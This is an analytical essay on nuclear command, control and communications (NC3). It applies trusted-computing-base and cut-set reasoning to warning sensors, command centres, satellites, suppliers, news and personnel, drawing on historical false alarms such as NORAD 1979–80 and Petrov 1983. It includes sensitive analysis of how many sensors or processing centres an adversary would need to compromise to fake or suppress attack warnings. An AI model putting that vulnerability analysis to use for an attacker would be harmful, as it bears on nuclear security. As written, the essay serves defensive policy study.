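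On a broad reading, the existing words are enough, because detecting a threat includes telling it apart from things that are not threats. Nobody can detect a fire with a smoke alarm that rings all day. Harvey similarly describes the official function as "clear, unambiguous, and timely detection". Avin and Amadae's examples also favour the broad reading. They include the networks that bring news to civilian officials among the peripheral systems that could pose a threat, because news may affect officials' decisions. A false news story leaves the sensors and the launch system working, so it matters mainly because it can mislead people with authority.

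The broad reading fits rare errors poorly. Suppose a system catches every real attack but also reports a false one every twenty years. A single false report could start a war, yet it is odd to call it a failure of detection, because the system's operators can clearly detect threats and there was no threat to detect that day.

The reading also affects which components belong to the TCB. For example, a data feed might be able to add false missiles to the commanders' screens but not to hide or delay a report of a real one. That feed is inside the TCB under the broad reading, or if the policy has a fourth requirement. Otherwise it is outside, and nobody has to check it.

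Adding a separate fourth requirement is the better fix, because missed attacks and false warnings trade off against each other, and an analyst who files both under "detection" cannot say which of them a design change makes worse. If operators make a sensor more sensitive, it will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree has the opposite effect, much as the two-person rule does with people. To avoid mistaking something else for an attack, the United States uses infrared satellites and then radars, which rely on different physical methods, but it loses the minutes it takes the radars to see the missiles.

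Lindsay argues that a threat is credible only if punishment comes when an adversary crosses a red line, "and only when" it does. Adversaries who expect punishment whatever they do have little reason to hold back. A launch on a false warning punishes a state that has crossed no line, so a policy meant to protect deterrence should forbid it, even if everyone involved has proper authority.

Adding the requirement would not make it enforceable by blocking. It is a safety property, since a wrongful launch happens at a definite moment, but Basin and colleagues assume that an observer of the system can see everything a policy mentions. A lock on a weapon can test a code, but it cannot directly check events in the outside world, such as whether missiles are really on their way. Any monitor would have to rely for that on the sensors whose reports are in doubt.

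### Other omissions

The three requirements also omit accidents. If a bomber crashes and its bomb explodes, the accident violates none of them, because nobody launched anything. Cortino and Murphy, by contrast, include accidental launch and detonation in the American version of "never".

The Department of Defense's Directive 3150.02 has four surety standards, where "surety" means roughly the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. They call for positive measures to stop a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion, to prevent deliberate arming or launch except under war orders or on the direction of a competent authority, to prevent inadvertent arming or launch, and to keep the weapons secure.

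| Event | Avin and Amadae's three requirements | US surety standards |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb explodes in a plane crash | Not covered | Covered |
| A thief sets off a stolen weapon where it stands | Not covered if "launch" is taken literally | Covered |
| A crew fires without an order | Covered | Covered |
| A valid launch order never arrives | Covered | Not covered |
| A leader launches on a false warning | Depends on the reading of "detect" | Not covered |
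| A leader cannot recall bombers | Not covered | Not covered |
| A leader orders an irrational attack | Not covered | Not covered |

The four surety standards cover "never" more thoroughly than the three requirements do, but none of them requires that a weapon work when a leader orders its use. They are standards for looking after weapons, so an official assessing whether deterrence would work would need other documents as well. The three requirements have a wider scope, but they would be a poor guide for designing a bomb that has to survive a fire.

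Recall is another "always" requirement. Harvey notes that two-way communication with bombers allows a leader to call them back before they strike, and that the command network must also carry orders to cease hostilities. A ballistic missile cannot be called back in flight, so a stop order has to arrive before launch. A recall requirement would also conflict with the launch requirement, because an adversary who could forge the recall message could turn back a genuine retaliation.

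An irrational leader is a harder problem to fix. A president who orders an unprovoked attack in a rage is still the authorised person, so civilian control does not prevent the launch. A state could extend the two-person rule to the decision itself by requiring a second official to consent. The TCB for launch would then include that official and every link needed to reach them. During a missile attack, failure to reach either person within a few minutes could prevent a valid response.

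## Which command and warning systems belong

Once the requirements are clear, an analyst can test whether each part of a nuclear command system belongs to the TCB. The simplest test applies the Orange Book's exclusion rule to one component at a time. A component belongs if it could break a requirement by misbehaving while everything else works. Misbehaving includes giving false information as well as going silent, so the test covers a warning satellite that reports a nonexistent launch as well as one that misses a real launch. The cause doesn't matter, because a worn-out part and an intruder can produce the same wrong message.

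### Testing one component at a time

This test confirms that "a, b and c" in Avin and Amadae's definition has to mean any one of the three requirements. If a system had to meet all three, the TCB of nuclear deterrence would be empty or close to it. The most likely candidate is a headquarters such as STRATCOM's, where staff follow events around the world and send orders to the forces, but other centres could take over both jobs if it went silent.

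Backups also cause problems when the test covers only one requirement. The telephone, satellite and radio networks for launch orders back one another up, so testing one component at a time would exclude all three, even though they are the only means of sending the order. Adding a backup to a vital component would likewise leave both off the list of things to check.

If "undermine" is read as weaker than "break", the trusted computing base would include almost everything on a missile base. On that reading, losing one network out of three arguably undermines the launch requirement, because it leaves less margin for further losses even though orders still arrive. But almost everything on the base adds some margin, including the snowploughs that keep the roads open, so an analyst would have no reason to leave any of it out.

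### Cut sets

Reliability engineers account for backups by looking for cut sets. A cut set is a group of components whose joint failure breaks a requirement, but which would no longer break it if any one of them worked. Without that second condition, every component would qualify, because even an irrelevant one could be added to a group whose failure already breaks the requirement.

Under the better test, a component belongs to the TCB for a requirement if it is in at least one cut set for that requirement. The telephone, satellite and radio networks together form a cut set for launch, so all three belong. A component that passes the simple test is a cut set by itself.

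This version also satisfies the Orange Book's rule that nobody should need to trust the excluded components, even if they all fail together. If some group of excluded components could break a requirement, an analyst could remove members one by one for as long as the rest could still break it. The remaining components would form a cut set, so they would already be on the list and could not have been excluded.

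A state can be less sure of some items on the list than others. If engineers could make the radio network certain to work, launch orders would get through whatever happened to telephones and satellites. A requirement is safe if at least one member of each of its cut sets is sure to work. The American "thin-line", the part of the network that must keep the president connected to commanders even during a nuclear attack, looks like an attempt to achieve this. This approach saves effort only where cut sets have two or more members, because a cut set with one member leaves no choice about what to trust.

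The size of a cut set is therefore as important as membership. An adversary has to compromise every member of some cut set to break the requirement, so a component whose compromise is enough by itself deserves much closer inspection than one that matters only if four others are compromised too.

### When sensors have to agree

Suppose *n* sensors watch for an attack, and officers declare one only if at least *k* sensors report it. An adversary has to compromise *k* sensors to create a false warning, and has to silence *n* − *k* + 1 to suppress a real one, because silencing only *n* − *k* would leave *k* still reporting.

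| Rule | Sensors an adversary must compromise to create a false warning | Sensors an adversary must compromise to suppress a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 must report | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 must report | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 must report | 2 | 2 |

With two sensors, officers can prevent a single bad one from creating a false warning or from suppressing a real one, but not both. The two numbers in each row add up to *n* + 1, so a stricter rule makes false warnings harder to create and real ones easier to suppress by the same amount. Only adding sensors can make one kind of failure harder to cause without making the other easier. For both kinds to require at least *m* compromised sensors, a state needs 2*m* − 1 sensors, which means three for *m* = 2 and five for *m* = 3.

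The American practice of confirming satellite warnings by radar, which the Congressional Research Service calls "dual phenomenology", would be a 2-of-2 rule if applied strictly. Sunlight glinting off clouds might trigger an infrared sensor, but it would not produce a radar echo, so a false warning would need two unrelated errors. Under such a rule, however, the failure of either kind of sensor could block a real warning.

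American officers have not applied it as a strict rule at every stage. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, gives an example. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported a missile launch. Its report led to a threat assessment conference, at which senior military officials tried to establish whether an attack was under way. One sensor was therefore enough to trigger a conference, although officers would presumably have wanted more evidence before recommending retaliation. Fewer components have to fail together to cause a false alarm than to cause a launch in response to one.

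Confirmation is also unavailable in some areas. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes 2026) examines a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction, which the command may since have replaced. Under that instruction, the infrared or radar system was rated green, the highest rating, if it covered at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come. Radar could therefore be rated green even if it could not confirm satellite warnings in up to a quarter of that area.

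New weapons may widen the gap between satellite detection and radar confirmation. According to the Mitchell Institute (2022), an American think tank on air and space power, China and Russia are fielding low-flying hypersonic missiles that American ground-based radars cannot track in time to give warning. Officers who waited for radar might wait too long, but if they acted on the satellites alone, they would lose the protection of a second sensor.

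The American system also has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, which provide a third source of evidence besides satellites and radars. In principle, the system could require two of the three sources to agree, so that neither the satellites nor the radars could create or suppress a warning alone. But the explosion sensors can't detect an attack until a weapon has exploded, so they can help only if the president is prepared to wait until then before deciding.

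American commanders have chosen a looser rule for attacks on forces overseas. Hayes reports that under the 2011 instruction they accepted more false reports in exchange for speed, because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. In peacetime, operators at these regional warning sites had to take two separate actions to release a missile report. A site commander could reduce this to one in a crisis or war, when a false report would be most dangerous. The second action protects against accidental release, but not against a compromised operator, who can take both actions.

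### Common-cause failure

Counting sensors is informative only if they fail independently. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that officers use a 2 of 3 rule and that an adversary has a probability of 0.01 of compromising each sensor, independently of the others. The probability of compromising two or more is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

Now suppose that all three sensors send their data through one processing centre, and that the adversary has a probability of 0.001 of compromising it. A compromised centre can invent or delete warnings whatever the sensors report. The total probability of a false warning becomes

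0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0013.

The centre is ten times harder to compromise than any one sensor, yet it accounts for about three-quarters of the risk. Adding two more sensors and requiring three of the five to agree would cut the sensors' contribution to about 0.00001, but the total would still be about 0.0010. Halving the centre's vulnerability would lower the total further, to about 0.0008, even with the original three sensors.

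Adding a second centre makes a real warning harder to suppress but a false one easier to create. If either centre can issue a warning, which is the 1 of 2 rule applied to processing centres, the adversary has to silence both to suppress a warning. Under the same assumptions, the probability of that is one in a million. To create a false warning, the adversary needs to compromise only one centre, and the probability of compromising at least one roughly doubles, to 0.002.

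The American infrared satellites raise this question. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, the system consists of satellites in two kinds of orbit and ground centres for control and data processing. In 2011, according to Hayes, two fixed ground sites sometimes operated at once and both could release data, but only one was "prime". The instruction also covered the loss of both. If data lines or the central warning computers failed, staff at the sensor sites could read their reports aloud to the warning centre in a set format. A spoken report is slow, but it avoids the computers that the other routes share.

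A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several supposedly independent components at once. NORAD's history suggests that such failures are a practical problem. GAO lists five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. One followed a radar error involving the rocket body. Another followed a Soviet training exercise in which submarines launched four missiles, one of which appeared to be on a path that might reach the United States. The other three began with problems in NORAD's computers. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, but in most of them the trouble arose after the data had left the sensors.

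The first of the computer faults occurred on 9 November 1979, when someone accidentally fed data from a test scenario into the live warning system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* reports that NORAD officials took only three minutes to recognise and correct the error. Even so, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the warning woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when he learned that it was false.

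The other two computer faults, on 3 and 6 June 1980, had the same cause. NORAD continually sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a missile warning, usually with zeros in the spaces for the number of attacking missiles. A faulty component in the communications computer began putting other numbers in those spaces, and several command posts received indications of a mass attack. Extra sensors would not have helped, because the fault was downstream of all the sensors.

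GAO (1985) later told Congress that the part was a 46-cent chip, and that fixing the chip, the test procedures and related facilities had cost over $16 million. A declassified command history published by the National Security Archive records that one airborne command post took off in seven minutes in response to the first alarm. The history attributes the fault to a circuit that "simply wore out".

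Although a second communications computer stood by while the first handled live data, GAO still called this part the system's "single most critical element" because it controlled all communications. A standby machine is useful if the first one stops, but in June 1980 the first one kept running and sent wrong numbers, so there was no obvious moment to switch.

NORAD's repairs made the cut sets larger, so that a bad chip could put a false attack on everyone's screens only if a check or a person also failed. NORAD changed the test messages so that they no longer resembled warnings. It added software to compare each outgoing message with the data used to create it, and a display that showed the staff what other command posts were receiving. NORAD's commander also took over the release of outgoing warnings.

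Components that look unrelated on a wiring diagram can depend on the same building or utilities. STRATCOM's old headquarters in Nebraska had three chillers cooling its computers. Hayes quotes General Robert Kehler, then STRATCOM's commander, as saying that if any one of them stopped, "we have to start shutting down computers". In the notation above, this is a 3 of 3 rule, with each chiller a cut set of one for full operation of the building. Two burst water pipes in the winter of 2010–11 also caused significant outages. STRATCOM moved to a new building in 2018, and less than a year later the Missouri River flooded much of the surrounding base. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same base is home to the E-4B, a command aircraft for use if ground centres are destroyed. A flood there threatens both the headquarters and one of its backups, although the aircraft can leave if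 the crews have notice.

Age is another common cause, since parts made at the same time tend to wear out together. Davis (2026), in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces*, told the Senate that the Minuteman missile system had 410 "age-out risks" that could affect its availability. Davis commands Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles, and was asking for money to maintain and replace them. When a part breaks in one launch centre, neighbouring centres can take over, but this backup is less reliable if the same part is failing in all of them.

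### The main American systems

The table applies the cut-set test to the main publicly described American systems. Each row covers a whole system, so a single satellite or radar may have further backups within its row. Detection here includes avoiding false warnings.

| System | Requirement it mainly serves | Main backups | How it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | Detection | Radars, but only later in the missiles' flight | Alone, if leaders need early warning or insist on two kinds of sensor; otherwise in a cut set with the radars |
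| Early-warning radars | Detection | Infrared satellites | Alone, if leaders insist on two kinds of sensor; otherwise in a cut set with the satellites |
| Ground stations that process satellite data | Detection | A second station; spoken reports | In a cut set for suppressing a warning; possibly alone for creating a false one |
| Pentagon and STRATCOM command centres | Launch | Each other; airborne command posts | In a cut set |
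| Airborne command posts (E-4B and E-6B) | Launch | Command centres on the ground | In a cut set |
| Protected communications satellites | Launch | Land lines, radio and relay aircraft | In a cut set |
| Shore stations sending very-low-frequency radio to submarines | Launch | E-6B relay aircraft; satellite links | In a cut set |
| Launch control centres for land-based missiles | Launch; no unauthorised launch | For launch, neighbouring centres and the E-6B | In a cut set for launch; for unauthorised launch, it depends on who holds which codes |

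The only systems that may individually belong to the trusted computing base are warning systems. A launch order can go out from several places by several routes, so an adversary would have to block many of them at once. This is consistent with Avin and Amadae's concession that they find it difficult to describe how an adversary could interfere with an authorised launch. Warning comes from fewer kinds of source, and meeting the strictest form of the requirement, a confirmed report within minutes, uses all of them.

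Extra routes do not protect against unauthorised launch. Forces that will act on a valid order from any route follow a 1 of *n* rule, so a forger needs only one route. Authentication stops the forger, because crews act only on an order that carries the right codes. A satellite that merely relays messages cannot produce those codes. If the authentication is sound, the satellite is outside the TCB for unauthorised launch, no matter how it behaves, but every person and place with access to the codes may belong inside. The satellite is still inside the TCB for launch, because it could fail to deliver a genuine order.

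Some of the backups in the table are less separate than they look. The E-6B serves both submarines and land-based missiles, so a fault that grounded the whole fleet would take a backup away from both forces at once. According to the Congressional Research Service, the planned replacement, the E-130J, will only relay orders to submarines, and the Air Force has begun looking for another way to do the E-6B's work with land-based missiles. Two fleets will probably cost more, but a fault in one type of aircraft would no longer affect both jobs.

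Cortino and Murphy write that at least one of the four E-4Bs is in the air at all times. This is doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service's description of the aircraft's base and mission mentions no continuous airborne patrol. Whether one is always airborne affects the cut sets. An aircraft already in flight could survive a surprise attack on its base, but one on the runway needs several minutes' notice to get away. If all four can be on the ground at once, the warning satellites help to protect the launch requirement as well as detection, because an adversary who suppressed the warning might also destroy the command aircraft.

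An official description of a system as "critical" does not settle which cut sets it belongs to. In a budget statement, the word may mean only that the system is important enough to fund. Davis calls the emergency communications built into the Minuteman system, which carry orders to the missile crews, a "critical link". The crews need those links to carry out their mission, but an airborne crew can also launch the missiles, so for the launch requirement the links belong in a cut set with the aircraft.

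### What public sources cannot settle

Public documents are good evidence that a component belongs to the TCB, but much weaker evidence that its backup is independent. Two communication routes with different names may share a cable duct, a power supply or a piece of software. According to GAO, NORAD's warning system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions in 1981. A public list of its critical parts drawn up before June 1980 would probably not have singled out the 46-cent chip that failed that month.

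Even people with full access would find the search laborious. If the American system has 250 parts, as some estimate, there are 31,125 pairs to test and about 2.6 million groups of three. Each part may be an entire fleet of aircraft or a network of radars, with thousands of components of its own. Engineers can rule out most combinations by tracing the flow of messages, but only if their diagrams show all the connections, and some may not because NC3 grew piecemeal over decades.

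Secrecy hides backups as well as weaknesses. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction included a procedure for losing both main processing sites, but the military redacted much of it before releasing the document. An unknown backup would make some cut sets larger than public sources suggest, and an unknown shared component would make others smaller. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which error is more common. The distribution of launch codes is also secret, so public sources do not show how many people or places would have to be compromised to produce a convincing order.

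Even if every document were public, we still wouldn't know whether the radars belong in the trusted computing base on their own, because that depends on whether a president would act on satellite data without radar confirmation. Military procedures can recommend confirmation, but the president decides whether to launch, and might insist on radar evidence in a calm week but not in a crisis.

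## Whether shared satellites, simulators, suppliers and people belong

Warning radars and launch control centres are obvious candidates for the TCB, because nuclear command is a large part of their purpose. The peripheral systems that Avin and Amadae name are less obvious candidates: satellites that relay messages and images, planning simulators, logistics, and the networks that bring news to the public and to civilian officials. An analyst can apply the cut-set test to these too, but only with some idea of how far their failures spread, and the best public evidence of that comes from past incidents.

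### Five failures

None of the failures in the table led to a launch, so in each case something other than the failed component kept the requirement from being violated. Whatever did so probably shares a cut set with the failed component. "No false launch" is short for the suggested fourth requirement, against launching on a false warning.

| Failure | What failed | Requirement at risk | What stopped the consequence |
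|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Test data entered the live warning computers | No false launch | Satellite data showed no missiles |
| NORAD, 3 and 6 June 1980 | A chip in a communications computer | No false launch | Staff compared several warning sources |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | Warning satellites mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches | No false launch | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
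| Russia, 25 January 1995 | Norway's notice of a research rocket did not reach the radar crews | No false launch | Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia |
| Wyoming, 23 October 2010 | A badly seated circuit card cut off fifty missiles | Launch; no unauthorised launch | An airborne crew could still have launched the missiles; an impostor would presumably still have needed the codes |

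Both NORAD alarms reached the nuclear forces. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines, and staff at the warning centres needed a few minutes to establish that the alarm was false, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* The error was easier to recognise because the faulty chip produced absurd numbers. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980* describes screens that showed 2 incoming missiles, then 0, then 200. If the chip had produced a steady 200, the staff would have depended more on the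 sensors.

In 1983, sensors on Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust. No part was broken, but the system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes a similar false alarm in 1960, when a radar in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles after picking up the moon rising over Norway.

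In 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from northern Norway to study the aurora. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar operators. To them the rocket resembled a missile from an American submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated his nuclear briefcase. The loss of a component as peripheral as a diplomatic notice had removed one of the safeguards against a false launch.

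The Wyoming fault is the only one of the five that mainly affected launch. The airborne crews were a real safeguard, but it also helped that nobody needed to fire the missiles that morning. The other four cases concern false warnings, which probably overstates how much more common those are than other failures. No state has fired nuclear missiles at the United States or Russia, so their warning systems have had no opportunity to miss a real attack.

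### Simulators

The 1979 alarm is the best evidence for including simulators. The test data did harm because the test system had a path to the live screens. Any test tool with such a path belongs to the TCB. Engineers can remove the tool from the TCB by cutting the path, without improving the tool itself.

A planning simulator could do damage more slowly. If staff used one to estimate how long an order takes to reach the bombers, and it gave four minutes when the true figure was nine, they would write plans that fail even if every radio worked. Exercises with real crews would probably expose the error, so the simulator and the exercises belong to the same cut set.

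Exercises cannot reproduce some conditions, however. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, observes that engineers designed the main nuclear command systems to work amid nuclear explosions, but nobody has ever tested them end to end in that environment. If a simulator is the main evidence that a radio link would survive, exercises offer little protection against an error in the simulator.

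### Entanglement

Harvey notes that some parts of the American command system serve only the nuclear mission, while others also serve ordinary military operations. Analysts call this sharing entanglement. Until the mid-1980s the United States used its warning satellites only to look for nuclear-armed missiles. They now also help direct defences against conventional ones, according to James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. The overlap is still growing. Lin cites General Hyten's 2020 statement that NC3 would operate in elements of a planned network linking the sensors and weapons of all the armed services.

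Avin and Amadae see two dangers in entangled systems. Officials often do not think of these systems as nuclear, so they scrutinize the systems' security less. An adversary may also attack one believing this is an ordinary act of war, perhaps without knowing that the system has a nuclear role, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear forces.

They offer no comparison of shared and nuclear-only systems to support the claim about scrutiny. The claim is doubtful for warning satellites, since everyone who runs them knows what they are for. It is more plausible for a logistics database whose managers may never have asked which of their customers handle nuclear weapons.

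*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) bases its fuller argument about the danger of misreading on the fact that China or Russia, in a conventional war with the United States, would have strong military reasons to attack American warning systems. A shorter account, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018), gives an example of what Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Russia fires conventional missiles at targets in Europe, and American defences stop too many of them. Russia therefore attacks the early-warning system that helps those defences. Washington sees its nuclear warning system under attack and concludes that Russia is clearing the way for a limited nuclear strike on the United States.

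American war plans could add to the pressure. They aim to limit the damage of a nuclear war, in part by finding the enemy's mobile missiles, which depends on some of the same satellites. If the satellites were failing, leaders might fear that they would soon lose the chance to act, a mechanism Acton calls the "damage-limitation window". He later added a preface saying that he does not believe such operations would work against China or Russia. His point is that leaders in a war might still be reluctant to give them up.

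American strikes on shared Chinese or Russian systems could have a similar effect by convincing the country attacked that strikes on its nuclear forces would follow. Acton thinks that country would be more likely to make nuclear threats than to use nuclear weapons immediately. He adds that a state that finds intruders in its warning computers may mistake spying for sabotage.

Entanglement does not change the cut sets, but it makes their members more likely to fail because it gives an enemy a reason to attack them in a conventional war. It also adds a route to a false launch that requires no false message. When a warning satellite goes dark, officers may treat the loss of its data as evidence that a nuclear attack is coming.

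Kroenig and Massa reject this whole line of reasoning in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* They call its "use it or lose it" logic false and point out that states have often used dual-capable systems without starting a nuclear war. That record is reassuring about ordinary use but less informative about Acton's scenario, because the United States has not fought a major war against Russia or China since it began to depend on warning satellites. The misinterpreted warning he describes also requires only that leaders misjudge what the enemy will do next, not that they fear losing their weapons.

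Separate nuclear systems would make an attack easier to interpret. An article in War on the Rocks argues that if American warning systems had only a nuclear function, an adversary's only reason to attack them would be to prepare for nuclear use. Acton considers separation among several options and finds that all of them involve trade-offs.

### Commercial satellites

American launch orders sent by satellite travel over military satellites. Defense Daily's *Space Force Holding Reverse Industry Day For Evolved Strategic SATCOM* lists six satellites of the current type and five of an older one. The Space Force has hired Boeing to build the first two of a new series, which it wants to begin initial operations in fiscal 2032. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Space Force expects it could come to rely heavily on privately owned satellites for military work in general.

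*Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk* (Shabbir, 2026), an opinion piece published in the trade publication SpaceNews in April 2026, argues that "hybrid NC3" makes command more resilient and flexible but blurs the line between civilian and military targets, so an attack on a civilian system could look like the opening of a nuclear first strike. Shabbir wants states to classify any shared space system that supports NC3 as strategic infrastructure, whoever owns it, which would amount to an official list of TCB members in orbit.

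The piece is more convincing about shared use than about commercial ownership. Shabbir defines hybrid NC3 as state-managed infrastructure that serves both civilian and military purposes. The American examples include government-run systems such as GPS and missile-warning satellites that also detect wildfires. None of the examples involves a launch order sent over a company's satellite.

There is still a serious case for large satellite networks, which would be very hard to destroy with missiles. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) opens by quoting General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, who asked how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400 of them. But satellites in one network tend to run the same software and have the same operator. If orders had no other route,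 the operator alone would be a cut set, because one bad update or one decision by the owner could stop all 400 from relaying them.

Ukraine has depended on the Starlink satellites of the American company SpaceX, and Elon Musk's decisions about how Ukraine could use them sometimes upset Ukrainian officials, according to Hindustan Times' *Governments’ New Must-Have*. The Potomac Institute's *Targets Treaties and Trade Secrets* (2026) accepts that commanders will not be able to influence every part of a network that mixes military and commercial satellites, and recommends planning for this.

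The effect on the TCB depends on whether a commercial network supplements the military satellites or replaces them. Adding it as another route for launch orders is an improvement because it enlarges a cut set, so more components would have to fail before the orders were blocked. If the Pentagon replaced military satellites with it to save money, the Pentagon would be trusting a company's staff and software in place of its own.

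Even a purely additional network would raise Acton's problem, since an enemy fighting a conventional war would have reason to attack something that also carried nuclear orders. Cleobury and Mennesson (2025) argue in *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability* that states should commit not to target NC3 satellites. Few governments would keep such a promise in wartime if the same satellites were guiding the other side's troops.

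### Suppliers and warhead codes

Parts used in a launch belong to the TCB by the ordinary test. Their supplier also belongs, even though it takes no part in the launch, if it could deliver a faulty part without anyone catching it. The Orange Book addressed this risk in its highest class by requiring a controlled route for delivering a TCB to the customer, so that what arrived matched the approved version. Lin points out that aircraft, submarines and missiles contain electronics and software from many suppliers, any of which might give an attacker a way in.

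Power companies are suppliers too. In the late 1970s, lightning struck the mountain that housed NORAD's warning computers and disabled all of them for more than an hour and some for more than twelve, according to officials cited in a newspaper report of the time, *U.S. early warning system ‘a $15 billion bungle’*. NORAD had no uninterruptible power supply. With a reliable one, a power outage would have disabled the computers only if the backup had also failed.

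Logistics failures are usually slower and easier to see. If spare parts stop arriving, mechanics notice and commanders can make do for a while. A wrong part in a correctly labelled box is more dangerous, because it may be installed in a missile and go unnoticed until the missile is needed.

The software used to certify American warheads is a special case. The United States has not produced an entirely new nuclear explosive device since the Cold War and observes a voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. Lin explains that scientists therefore judge whether each weapon still works from non-nuclear tests, data from old explosions and computer simulations. Someone who subtly altered the programs or databases could corrupt those judgements. Lin considers a rogue insider with the right clearances the hardest such threat to address, although the laboratories have many safeguards against it.

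The simulation codes belong to the TCB if the launch requirement includes a working weapon. Read literally, it does not, since a missile with a dud warhead still launches. But Avin and Amadae require a "nuclear response", which a warhead that fails to explode hardly provides.

How directly simulators belong depends on the error. A code that wrongly indicates that a warhead is sound does harm only if the warhead has a defect, so the two faults form a cut set for that weapon. A code that wrongly indicates a defect could do harm by itself. Engineers would try to fix a sound warhead, and because they judge fixes largely by simulation, the same code could lead them to approve a damaging change. Non-nuclear tests might reveal the mistake. If they did not, it could affect every warhead of that design, and building more of them would not help.

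There is little public evidence that outsiders could reach these codes. In December 2020 the Department of Energy was hit by an attack that spread through software from the company SolarWinds. The department reported that the malicious code had reached only business networks and not the functions essential to national security. Lin is cautious about such assurances, because organisations often find that networks they believed to be separate are not. He is less worried about the computer-controlled machines that shape warhead components, since inspectors would probably catch a slightly misshapen part.

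### The news

According to Lin, a president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons may consult social and traditional media, among other sources. A false story can change how leaders interpret an ambiguous warning, though it cannot launch a missile directly.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a particular warning is a thousand times more likely to appear during a real attack than at any other time. On a quiet day, officials might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000 before they see the warning, which should then raise it to about 9 per cent. If false reports of fighting had already led them to put the chance at 1 in 100, the same warning would raise it to about 91 per cent, even though the sensors had behaved identically.

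Avin and Amadae therefore have a reasonable argument for counting news networks under the no-false-launch requirement. The argument rests on how people weigh evidence rather than on any known incident, since news played no part in the five failures above. It does not extend easily to the other requirements, because a false story does not stop a satellite from reporting an attack, block a president's order or give anyone launch codes.

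### People

The Orange Book's definition does not include people, but the exclusion rule seems to require counting them. Someone loaded the test data at NORAD in 1979, and a circuit card can come loose if a technician doesn't seat it properly. Leaving people out can also make backups look more independent than they are. Two radios from different manufacturers share a weakness if the same technician services both.

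Counting people also lets an analyst credit them for the failures they stop. If the analysis left out Petrov and his superiors, the Soviet satellites of 1983 would look like a cut set of one, meaning that a sensor error alone could cause a false launch. In fact, a false launch also required a series of human errors. The system therefore depended on these people, but that is little evidence of their reliability. Another officer might have reported the same alarm as genuine. In computer security terms, Petrov was trusted, but nobody could have known beforehand how trustworthy he would be.

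People belong in the TCB because the policy depends on them, whether or not anyone can verify them. One objection is that nobody can analyse a person completely, so including people defeats the purpose of a TCB. That is a good reason to rely on fewer people, or to make them work in pairs, but not to leave them off the list.

A better objection is that a security policy governs what people may do, so the people it authorises are not part of the mechanism that enforces it. A clerk who is cleared to read a secret file and repeats its contents to a spy has not broken the computer's access rules. By the same reasoning, a president who orders a launch is a user of the system rather than a component.

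This objection applies only to some roles. Missile crews, technicians and warning officers carry out the policy much as a program would, so they belong. The launch requirement exists to serve the president's orders, so the president is a user and outside the TCB for that requirement. The president is inside the TCB for the no-false-launch requirement, because someone has to decide whether a warning is real before the forces act on it, and in the American system the president makes that decision alone. If the president decides wrongly, nothing further along the chain can correct the mistake.

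### The objection that everything counts

If technicians belong, the same reasoning seems to include the instructors who trained them, the members of Congress who fund the network, and the voters who elect Congress and the president, because all of them could undermine a requirement if they behaved badly enough. Such a TCB would be far larger than the American NC3 network, which some estimates put at about 250 systems. It would not help an engineer decide what to inspect, because it would include the whole country.

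Avin and Amadae do not go this far. They mention budget-setting authorities and arms control campaigners as part of the attack surface, but a person can be part of the attack surface without being in the TCB. However, they do count news networks among the systems that support NC4ISR, and their definition sets no obvious limit on which other systems count.

An analyst could limit the list by counting a component only if its failure could break a requirement before anyone notices and corrects it. This would exclude elections and budgets, because when Congress cancels a missile, commanders know and change their plans. It would include a faulty chip that a supplier delivered years earlier, since commanders do not know about the fault until the chip malfunctions. Hidden faults of that kind are among the most dangerous, and a rule that counted only causes arising during a crisis would miss them.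 News remains on the list because a false story can spread and break a requirement within an hour.

Grading components by how many others must also fail to breach a requirement is useful too, but it can mislead. Suppose that one component can breach a requirement alone and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, while three others breach it only if they all fail, and each has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing. The group is ten times more likely to cause the breach, at 1 in 1,000, although the method ranks each of its members as less important. The method is also best suited to components that either work or fail. A false story that raises the chance of a wrong decision from 2 to 3 per cent adds to the danger without completing any cut set.

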